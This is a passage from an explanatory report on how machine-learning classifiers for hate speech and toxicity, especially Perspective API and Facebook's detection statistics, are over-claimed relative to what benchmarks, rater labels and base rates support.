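# Over-claiming in machine learning: what classifiers promise and deliver on complex social judgements

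## What a classifier measures and what is claimed for it

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a post or a photograph, to a category, usually by computing a numerical score. Spam filters and programs that recognise handwritten digits are classifiers. Companies and governments now also use classifiers for judgements about people, such as whether a message is hateful, whether a traveller is lying, what a face reveals, or whether a student wrote an essay. Nearly all of these programs use machine learning, which means they derive the rules for a category from examples that people have already labelled, instead of following rules written by a programmer.

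An over-claim is a statement about what a system can do that goes beyond the evidence. Over-claims about social judgements tend to arise when a classifier estimates how a group of raters would label a sentence, but its maker or user describes it as detecting what the sentence means or what the writer wanted.

### From concept to verdict

Suppose a social network wants to find hateful posts, and someone comments on a news video, "They are animals, all of them."

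A classifier meant to detect hatred first needs a definition of it. Hatred is a construct, a defined concept that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) contrasts a person's height, which a ruler can measure, with socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, education, occupation and so on. Income on its own is a proxy, something observable that stands in for the construct. It is a fair proxy for most people but a bad one for an artist with a fortune and no salary.

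Measuring a construct requires an explicit definition. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of text that demeans social groups. The designer chooses the groups, picks a definition, and then names patterns that a reader can find in the text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Counting the patterns gives the measurement. Developers often skip this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) repeats scholars' long-standing complaint that computer scientists mostly offer neither a clear definition of the concept nor evidence that their test measures it.

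Under the animal pattern, the post counts as demeaning if "they" refers to refugees, but not if it refers to players on a losing football team or zoo animals.

To label the post, the network shows it to, say, five paid raters, and three of them mark it hateful. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which developers merge such answers into a single "ground truth" label, train a model on the labelled posts and test it on others that they have held back. Here the merged label is "hateful", and it does not show that two raters disagreed.

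Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. The model can use anything in the text that helps to predict the raters' answers, even if it has little to do with hatred. A large language model (LLM), which has learned from very large amounts of text and follows written instructions, can be used without this training because a developer can put the definition in the instructions. The developer still needs labelled posts to test how well the instructions work.

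The model gives each new post a score, such as 0.83. This score means an 83% chance that the post is hateful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 83% of posts with that score are hateful. The social network then picks a threshold, perhaps 0.8, above which the program flags a post. A lower threshold catches more hateful posts but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse, and that cannot be learned from the training data.

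At the end, a person sees the flag and reads it as "this is hate speech", or even as "she meant harm", although no step since labelling has added information about what this writer intended.

Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported a case of this last step for the Associated Press. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she typed "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The monitoring software on her school account flagged the chat, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched the girl and she spent the night in a cell. The chief executive of Gaggle, which made the software, said the school had not used it as intended, which is to give early warning before police are involved. He has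 a point about the source of the verdict, because the software only flagged the chat. Adults treated the flag as a finding about intent, in a state that had just made it compulsory to report any threat of mass violence against a school.

### Three claims about one score

People make three claims from a classifier's test results. The benchmark claim is that the model agrees with the labels on a fixed set of examples. The measurement claim is that the model measures the intended construct. The decision claim is that the model is good enough for a particular use, such as removing a post or questioning a pupil.

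Benchmarks began, oddly enough, as a cure for over-claiming. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace them to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had paid for years of grand promises about machine translation and vision. In the late 1980s it switched to narrow tasks with public data and a hidden test set, so that it could see whether anything was improving. The result of such a test is an average error:

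average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a post, f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for it, yᵢ is its label, ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch, and n is the number of test posts. The construct is not in the formula, so if the raters misjudged a post, a classifier output that repeats their error is scored as correct.

Even for new posts of the same sort, this average is a reliable estimate only if the test posts are independent of the model, they are a random sample from the population of interest, and there are enough of them. Small departures from these conditions matter. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, by following the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. Using a hate speech classifier on a different platform, or on next year's slang, is a larger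 change than that.

The measurement claim needs evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to capture. A good benchmark result cannot provide that evidence, as a case discussed by Jacobs and Wallach shows. In American health care, several models select patients for programmes that give extra care to those with the greatest needs. The models predict a patient's future costs, on the assumption that needier patients cost more. But people with poor access to care cost less at the same level of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar costs were not equally healthy. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong target.

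Agreement with labels can mislead even when the labels are sound. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) examines instructions for an LLM to judge whether a student's note on a text builds an original argument, which requires comparing the note with the text. The instructions had the model look for certain vocabulary. Adding the text to the input lowered the model's accuracy, although a model that was making the comparison should have benefited. This suggests that the model was not making the comparison, but does not prove it, because longer inputs can lower accuracy for other reasons.

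For the decision claim, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require that the rule for acting on the score reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting, treat subgroups fairly, and have no bad effects on the wider system. They add that a valid reading of a score does not by itself justify using the score, and that rejecting a use does not refute the reading.

A decision claim may also hold when the measurement claim fails. A crude list of slurs does not measure hatred, but it may be a good way to decide which posts a moderator looks at first. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, warns that quantification always means working with proxies instead of the constructs of interest, but still thinks machine learning is very likely the right tool for trying out a system that sorts cases by a given scheme. Describing the sorting as insight into the people sorted is an over-claim.

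### Why meaning and intent are hard targets

Any two people who check whether a post contains the word "animals" will agree, but they may disagree about whether it is hateful or what the writer intended, and the text alone can't settle either question.

Whether speech amounts to criminal incitement depends in large part on facts outside the text. International experts convened by the UN's human rights office drew up a test for it in Rabat in 2012. UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* summarises the test's six parts: the context, the speaker, the intent, the content, the extent of the expression, and the likelihood of harm. A classifier that receives only the post has the content and, at best, hints of the rest. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) adds that the judgement must take in local conditions, history and political tensions,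 and calls an independent judiciary vital for it. Criminal law sets a higher bar than the rules of a social network, which can ban a post without proving its author's state of mind. A developer can also give a model the surrounding thread or the account's history, which helps with context, but the model, like a human moderator, still has to infer intent.

Human raters also disagree with each other. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85% of comments, and even those who agreed that a comment was toxic differed on whether it was a threat or an insult. Gordon and colleagues collect similar figures from other studies. Expert moderators of one popular forum on Reddit disagreed with each other about 29% of removed posts. In a set of some 24,000 tweets, raters reached an overall agreement score of 92%, but they agreed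 mostly about tweets that nobody found hateful. Only 5% of the tweets were marked as hate speech by a majority of raters, and only 1.3% by all of them. One study found that giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to increase their agreement.

Gordon and colleagues measured how disagreement among raters affects a classifier's test score. They used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models had reached 0.95 against the merged labels on a well-known set of comments. The researchers estimated how often raters contradict themselves, removed that noise, and compared each prediction with every rater's own settled opinion. Even a classifier that reproduced every merged label would then score only 0.73. The same correction changed scores for object recognition very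 little. Because the limit comes from the raters, a stronger model does not raise it, and progress in AI since 2021 has not made the result out of date.

Raters' reactions are arguably the thing of interest when the label is toxicity, but raters can only infer a writer's state of mind. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 123 social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions, or none, each post expressed. Six strangers and five LLMs then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement), ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Strangers of the writer's own age group, sex and race did somewhat better than others, and the LLMs did better than the human raters on most emotions. The models dated from 2023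 and 2024, so current ones may well do better still. But a developer who trains and tests on strangers' labels, as most do, could not tell, because the benchmark would count a correct reading of the writer as an error wherever the strangers had misread the post.

### Error rates and rare categories

Even when nobody disputes the labels, a classifier can be right about nearly all cases and wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 posts are hateful. This is the base rate, the share of all cases that belong to the category sought. Suppose also that the classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the hateful posts, and a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that it flags 5% of the posts that are not hateful.

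| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not hateful | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier gets right: 94,950 out of 100,000, or about 95%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. More than five in six of the flags are wrong. In general,

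precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The second term in the denominator does the damage. Five per cent is a small fraction, but it is a fraction of 99,000.

The formula also shows how the same program can look excellent in a test. With recall and false positive rate unchanged, precision would be about 95% on a benchmark that is half hateful and half harmless, but under 2% at a base rate of 0.1%. For even half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.9%. Neither accuracy nor ROC AUC would show this low precision. A program that never flags anything would be 99% accurate on the invented posts, and ROC AUC compares hateful posts with harmless ones regardless of how many there are of each.

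Real figures are seldom complete enough to fill in the table. Lurye reports that Gaggle alerted the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 alerts about homework. By their judgement, precision was a little over a third. Recall is unknown, because nobody counted the troubled pupils the software missed. Precision of a third may be good enough if an alert leads to a quiet word with a counsellor, but it is far too low to justify an arrest.

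### Who claims what

*Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) uses the term claim–reality gap for the difference between the function or benefit that people claim for a system and what it delivers in use. This differs from an over-claim, which goes beyond the evidence available when someone makes it but might turn out to be true by luck. A gap can also appear after a careful claim, if the world changes or a buyer uses the system for a new purpose.

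Researchers over-claim when they move from a test result to a social benefit. Kou and colleagues cite papers that describe face recognition as close to human performance or convenient for a wide range of uses, and contrast them with the false arrest of Robert Williams after a face recognition error. One arrest does not establish an error rate, but their broader complaint is stronger. They argue that researchers usually support claims about social benefit with performance figures alone, which means using a claim about benchmark results in place of a claim about decisions.

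Vendors and buyers make similar claims. Officials in Lawrence say that the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That may be true, but companies don't disclose their false alarm rates, so outsiders can weigh the benefit against the errors only where a district has counted the false alarms itself.

Critics can also overstate what a system can do. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes overstated capabilities in its taxonomy of AI failures, and it also describes "criti-hype", warnings about a technology that accept its sellers' claims. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that many feared could steer voters by their personalities, but whose product turned out to be barely better than chance at scoring personality. Charges of hype should be dated, though, because they can become outdated. The paper also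 listed language models that produce hyper-realistic content among the inflated fears of 2022, and such content is now commonplace.

The opposite error is the under-claim, a statement about a system's limits that is stronger than the evidence supports. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) shows how easily sound research can lead to one. In 2017 two researchers found that small additions to a text could severely reduce a program's reading comprehension; the best system they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39 on the harder of their two tests. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on that test, but papers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed the weaknesses of language models, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. He expects that operators who can see that a system works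 for their purposes will stop listening to critics who say it doesn't, even when those critics correctly say that it harms someone else.

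## Perspective API: a toxicity score used as a measure of abuse

Perspective API is a free online service that scores a text for "toxicity" on a scale from 0 to 1. An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another, so a newspaper's comment system can send Perspective a reader's comment and receive a score in about a tenth of a second. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched the service in 2017 after working with Wikimedia on personal attacks in Wikipedia's discussion pages.

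*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces how Perspective spread. Online abuse had surged, Germany had just passed a law that obliged platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and human moderators could not read everything. Perspective was free, accepted raw text and carried Google's name. It eventually covered 18 languages. The New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

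The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool for this job, and Jigsaw's changing mission. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Researchers had come to depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it or compared other systems with it, and 18 critiqued it. The other 140 used its score as a measurement, so any fault in the score carried over into their results. Of those 140, 61 used it to grade the output of language models, 50 to measure the tone of online discussion, and 29 to filter the text that language models learn from.

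### From definition to score

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. A comment must meet both conditions to fit this definition, but the instructions for labelling the training data let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either one. A crude joke between friends is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave, so it doesn't fit the definition, but a rater following the instructions could mark it as toxic. The model therefore learned a broader category than the one Jigsaw describes to its users.

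The second condition is also a prediction about behaviour, and there is evidence against it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Toxic conversations on Twitter also tend to attract more replies than others. This evidence doesn't quite refute the definition, because people can leave a thread but stay on the platform, and the target of an insult may leave while onlookers arrive. But it suggests that the effect depends on the reader, whereas the score is assigned to the text regardless of who reads it.

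Perspective receives only the text, so the same words get the same score whoever wrote them, whomever they address and whatever came before. A study listed in Jigsaw's *Research* found that seeing the context changed a significant share of raters' labels, but that giving it to the classifiers of the time did not seem to make them more accurate. Leaving context out was therefore a reasonable engineering choice, although it meant the score could not reflect something that matters to human readers. Other researchers found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the documentation did not mention.

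The output looks like a probability, but Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection of texts of which half were toxic and half were not. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for that collection, they would be too high for a real website, where toxic comments are rarer. If s is the score and b is the base rate, and toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the collection, then

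share of comments with score s that are toxic = s × b / (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

At a base rate of 50%, the probability that a comment is toxic equals its score. At a base rate of 5%, only 11% of the comments scored 0.7 would be toxic. Researchers nevertheless turned scores into yes-or-no labels at thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold.

### Retraining without notice

Slurs and coded language change, so a toxicity classifier needs retraining. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving it version numbers that users could cite, and warned that it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this mattered using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers give to language models to see whether the models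 continue them with something toxic. The collection's creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023.

The number of openings with a score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper gives the fall as 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, although the two totals give 46%. The change was larger at the top of the scale. The creators had chosen 25,000 full sentences with scores of 0.75 or more, but in 2023 only about 5,200 sentences scored that high. These results compare one version of Perspective with another, so they can't show which was closer to human judgement. The later version may have raised fewer false alarms.

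Either way, the comparisons that researchers had built on the scores became less reliable. HELM, a benchmark that ranks language models, had used Perspective to score text from 37 models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text, 13 models got a different result and 24 changed rank, although the benchmark was only about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd (first is the least toxic) because its measured share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had such similar results that a small change in the score reordered them.

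The same problem affects research on making language models less toxic. One method had a published result of 33.2% on a measure of worst-case toxicity, but rescoring the same text only months after publication gave 23.6%. A researcher who scores a new method today but copies older methods' results from their papers may see an improvement that comes entirely from Perspective's retraining. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore everything, which will be impossible once the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between May and August 2026, so the archive can't be used to recover what earlier versions would have returned.

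### Rudeness, incivility and hate

One widely reported study used Perspective scores as evidence that politicians had become less civil. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) scored 1.3 million tweets that members of the US Congress had posted since 2009. They described Perspective as a validated classifier and read its score as the probability that an observer would find a tweet rude or disrespectful. The average rose from 11.8 out of 100 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019, which they reported as a 23% increase in incivility. The Star's *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (2022) told readers they were not imagining the change and repeated the 23% as a fact about how politicians talk.

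Frimer and colleagues did check the tool. They compared its scores with human ratings of incivility and found a correlation of 0.63, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A later test was much less favourable. Hartmann and colleagues report that Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with the verdicts of human coders on political incivility, and found a maximum F1 of 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall:

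F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that a third of the flagged tweets were uncivil and a third of the uncivil tweets were flagged. It could also mean that 20% of the flagged tweets were uncivil and 90% of the uncivil tweets were flagged. "Maximum" means that no other threshold gave a higher F1.

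The two findings are compatible. The correlation measures whether ruder tweets tend to get higher scores over the whole range, while F1 measures how well the score picks out the tweets that coders classed as uncivil, which is harder when such tweets are rare. A tool that is poor at judging single tweets can still detect a trend in the average of a million of them, provided that its errors stay the same over the years. The errors might change if, for instance, politicians began to tweet more about subjects whose vocabulary gets high scores. Frimer and colleagues also applied three other measures, of hate speech, uncivil words and swear words, and these generally rose too, which makes the direction of the trend fairly credible. The 23% figure is much less credible, because it assumes that the score is proportional to the amount of incivility, and there is no reason to think this of a score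 adjusted to an artificial half-toxic collection.

Hartmann and colleagues list this study among those that use the toxicity score for a different construct without admitting the mismatch. That seems a little harsh, because Frimer and colleagues define incivility as impolite language that observers typically find rude or disrespectful, which is close to the first half of Jigsaw's definition. The criticism fits better when researchers use the score to measure hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion and can be polite. One study found that Perspective recognised antisemitism only at a very basic level.

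A toxicity score can be a poor measure of a related construct such as stigma. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), psychologists labelled 470 texts that mentioned conditions such as schizophrenia and alcoholism, and judged that 87 of them expressed or described stigma. A toxicity classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.064 with these labels, too small to distinguish from chance. One paraphrased example insults nobody but is plainly stigmatising, because the writer doesn't want a woman with a history of alcohol problems anywhere near the family.

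### Identity terms and dialect

Some of the score's errors mainly affect particular groups. In an early evaluation, Jigsaw's own researchers found that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. This is probably because people often use the word "gay" in abusive comments, so a model trained on labelled comments learns to associate the word itself with toxicity. Jigsaw published the finding and later ran a public competition to reduce the problem, using about two million comments that raters had labelled for mentions of identity as well as toxicity.

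According to Hartmann and colleagues, later studies found that Perspective too often flags African American English, content by and about LGBT people, and reclaimed slurs. Academic classifiers are also biased against African American English. Perspective fails to flag some of the hatred aimed at marginalised groups, especially when it is implicit. It also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) found significant racial and gender differences in how well the tool performs, which is a problem for anyone using it to compare the abuse that different politicians receive.

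There are at least three possible explanations for the bias against African American English. Raters from outside the community may have misread friendly language as hostile, the instructions may have encouraged them to do so, or the training data may have contained the dialect mostly in quarrels. Each would call for a different remedy. Jigsaw's research shows that a rater's identity affects how they label comments that mention identity groups, but the company did not document who Perspective's raters were. Outsiders could therefore measure the bias but could not determine its cause.

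Language models can inherit these errors. Google, for example, has used Perspective to remove toxic text from its models' training data. If the filter wrongly discards African American English, a model trained on the remaining text has fewer examples of the dialect and may interpret and write it less well. A researcher who then uses Perspective to measure the model's toxicity will not notice the loss, because avoiding the dialect lowers the score. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar problem in research that used Perspective both to label the training data for classifiers and to evaluate them, so that a classifier could score better by copying Perspective's mistakes than by correcting them.

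### Raters who disagree

A more careful company could have fixed several of these faults, but raters would still disagree. Gordon and colleagues found a ceiling of 0.73 for ROC AUC on Jigsaw's competition data. Their method, called disagreement deconvolution, separates differences of opinion between raters from individual raters' slips and changes of mind, which look the same in the data.

The dataset has 1.8 million comments, each with answers from four to ten raters, and about 100,000 repeat answers from raters who saw the same comment again. Gordon and colleagues assume that each rater has a settled opinion of a comment, which is the answer they would give most often, and gives the other answer with probability p. Two answers from the same rater differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction, r, is

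r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Among comments that between 55% and 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so p is about 18%. The next step removes the slips from the observed answers. If t is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, the share whose settled opinion is "toxic" is

t* = (t − p) / (1 − 2p)

The correction moves a comment with six votes out of ten for "toxic" from 60% to about 65%. This makes raters look more united than their raw answers do, which helps the classifier. Finally, the researchers draw ten settled opinions for each comment and test the classifier against them.

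They did this for an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer and for a real model with the most popular design on the competition's discussion page.

| Classifier | Tested against | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | Merged labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always gives the majority's answer | Settled opinions | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
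| Competition model | Merged labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Competition model | Settled opinions | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The recall of 0.49 means that in about half of the cases where a rater's settled opinion is that a comment is toxic, most raters considered the comment harmless. A platform that follows the majority perfectly will leave all of those comments up. The competition model had already matched the imaginary model's ROC AUC, so better training could barely improve that score.

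The size of the correction is uncertain. A second way of estimating p, from patterns in how similar raters answer, gives a ceiling of 0.81 instead of 0.73. Gordon and colleagues also checked the method on 577 comments that some raters had judged three or more times, which made their settled opinions easier to establish. The correction moved the measured ROC AUC only about a third of the way towards the value based on those opinions. It also doesn't account for differences between the raters and the people who use the website. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that several factors shape how people perceive toxicity, including their own experience of harassment.

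Gordon and colleagues argue that a platform has to remove a comment or leave it up, and either choice will go against some people's opinion. This is true even if Perspective's score expresses disagreement, so that 0.6 means 60% of people would object. In later work they let moderators choose whose opinions the model should predict, a method they call jury learning. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that jury learning changed 14% of decisions about toxicity. Moderators who use it have to decide openly whose opinions count, although people will still disagree about what is toxic.

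### The maker's share and the users'

Jigsaw was more open than most companies that offer such tools. It published datasets, descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds and studies of the models' biases. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is one reason Perspective's faults are so well known, and that its closed competitors may be no better. Perspective also beat academic models in a test on a representative day of tweets, although it still did badly. It was originally meant only to help moderators find comments worth checking, and a score can do that without measuring toxicity well.

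Still, Jigsaw was responsible for some of the over-claiming. It gave users a definition that its raters had not followed, and an update without a version number leaves users thinking that the tool is unchanged. The company's closing notice credits Jigsaw and its users with demonstrating "the vital role machine learning plays in enabling online conversations to flourish", a claim about social benefit that neither a toxicity score nor a count of requests can support. *Critical Perspectives*, by Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins, tested the tool after an update that Jigsaw had said brought across-the-board improvements, and found troubling shortcomings in several categories of toxic language.

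Jigsaw also helped stretch the construct beyond toxicity. It lists among its own research *Correlating Self Report and Trace Data* (Hopp, Vargo and colleagues, 2020), which used Perspective to measure political incivility. The study found that people who admit to uncivil political talk online also tend to write posts that Perspective scores as uncivil. Most users of Perspective never collected this kind of validity evidence. It supports the claim that the score is related to incivility, but not that the score can identify an uncivil post or measure a percentage change in incivility.

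Researchers, not Jigsaw, chose to treat toxicity as hate speech, set thresholds without reporting them, and keep using the score for purposes where others had shown that it failed. Gordon told Stanford HAI that almost perfect test scores lead some people to think they can use such models as a black box for detecting toxicity. Some researchers were more careful, using Perspective's separate score for attacks on identity as a stand-in for hate speech and saying that the two differ. Motte's *Insult Politics* uses the toxicity score as its main measure of offensive tweets by members of Congress, but adds a second measure.

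It is hard to quantify how much responsibility users and Jigsaw each bear for the over-claiming, because Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers by how they used Perspective, not by whether they claimed too much. On the available evidence, users made most of the most far-reaching claims, which were about hatred, democracy and the safety of language models. Jigsaw withheld much of the information users needed to check those claims, such as version histories and details of the raters.

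Both habits could easily outlast the service. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so inherits its definition of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service uses one name for whichever model is latest, so the company can change the model without changing the name. Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor, and find that no existing classifier has both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures.

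## Hate speech detection on a random day of Twitter

The largest social networks built their own classifiers, which outsiders cannot test as they tested Perspective. The public knows about them mostly from figures the companies choose to publish. Facebook's best-known figure for hate speech was accurate, but it did not measure how much hate speech the company caught.

### What Facebook counted

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before Congress on 10 April 2018. According to Quartz, he was optimistic that AI would grasp some of the linguistic nuances of hate speech within five to ten years, but said the technology was not ready yet. Inverse reported that he also admitted to a higher error rate than he was happy with. His forecast for hate speech was cautious, but he sounded more confident about terrorism. NDTV quotes him as saying that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content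 Facebook took down, its AI flagged 99% before any human saw it.

Facebook's main statistic for hate speech, the proactive rate, has the same form:

proactive rate = removed posts that the company found before a user reported them / all removed posts

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the rate was 23.6% when the company first published it and had passed 97% by 2021.

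Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts. The company removes 50 of them, 49 of which its software found first. The proactive rate is 98%, although 950 hateful posts are still up, because the rate counts only removed posts. If the company stopped acting on users' reports, it would remove 49 posts instead of 50, and the rate would rise to 100%.

The invented figures are close to the reported ones. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wired report on documents that a former employee leaked in 2021, which indicate that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content. According to the Daily Maverick, one employee wrote that getting beyond 10% to 20% would be "very difficult" without a major change of strategy. A spokesman replied that the leaked statistic covered only automatic removals, and left out posts that human reviewers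 took down or that Facebook showed to fewer people. The objection is fair, but the company declined to say what share of hateful posts it demoted in this way.

Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked critics to look at prevalence instead. Facebook defines this as the share of content views that are of hate speech, and put it at 0.05%, down by almost half in nine months. Prevalence is a better measure because it includes the posts that the company missed. But it is low mainly because hate speech is rare. If Facebook removed 5% of hateful posts, and these would have drawn as many views as the others, then removing none would have raised prevalence only from 0.05% to about 0.053%. The fall by almost half must therefore have come mostly from something other than removal, such as demotion or a change in what people posted. Rosen credited AI with a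 significant part of the fall, but outsiders could not check the claim.

### Three tests of the same classifiers

To find out what a classifier misses, people have to read posts that no system has flagged. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, did this for Twitter. They began with an archive of 375 million tweets, all the publicly visible tweets from a 24-hour period around 21 September 2022. Other researchers had collected each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, which left Twitter little time to remove anything. The team randomly sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, and another 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. The resulting dataset, HateDay, has 240,000 tweets.

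Three trained raters labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label. A hateful tweet attacks or threatens people because of a characteristic such as religion, gender or political allegiance. An offensive one is abusive or profane without such a target, like "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones, by 2.5 to 1 in French and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

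The researchers then tested the most downloaded open classifiers for each language, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and two small LLMs from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They ran each classifier on HateDay and on two more familiar kinds of test. One was HateCheck, a collection of short examples written to probe known difficulties, such as a slur quoted to condemn it. The other combined the existing academic datasets for each language.

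They compared the results by average precision. To calculate it, one ranks the posts from the highest score to the lowest, then goes down the list and notes the precision each time recall increases:

average precision = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall among the first k posts. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the base rate, which is 0.7% for HateDay.

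Across all classifiers, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. Perspective, which usually did best, showed the same pattern:

| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
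| Indonesian | not covered | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | not covered | 31.4% | 6.5% |

The low base rate explains part of the drop. A classifier that flags half of the hateful posts and 1% of the others would have a precision of 98% on a test set where half the posts are hateful, but only 26% at HateDay's base rate of 0.7%.

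The academic datasets and HateDay also contain different material. Researchers who build a dataset usually look where hate is common, for instance by searching for slurs, because their raters would otherwise spend most of their time on harmless posts. A random day of Twitter includes far more kinds of harmless post than such a dataset, and so more ways to trigger a false alarm. Some classifiers may also have been trained on posts in the academic datasets. This could explain why the open classifier for Indonesian scored 90.2% on them and 3.5% on HateDay.

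An average precision of 9.4% is still about 13 times what a random ranking would achieve, so the scores contain information. But the researchers found no threshold for any language or country at which the best classifier had both precision and recall above 50%.

### Insults, quotations and missing targets

Offensive tweets caused many of the false alarms. Among the 50 tweets that the best classifier scored highest in each language or country, 32.3% on average were offensive but not hateful. In English, Arabic and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking. Insults and hate speech share a vocabulary, so a classifier that relies on swear words will do worse the more people swear without attacking a group.

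The top-ranked tweets also included neutral ones. Some quoted hate speech to report or criticise it. One user, for example, asked whether a certain political scientist was the one who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Other neutral tweets were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could judge them without the rest of the conversation.

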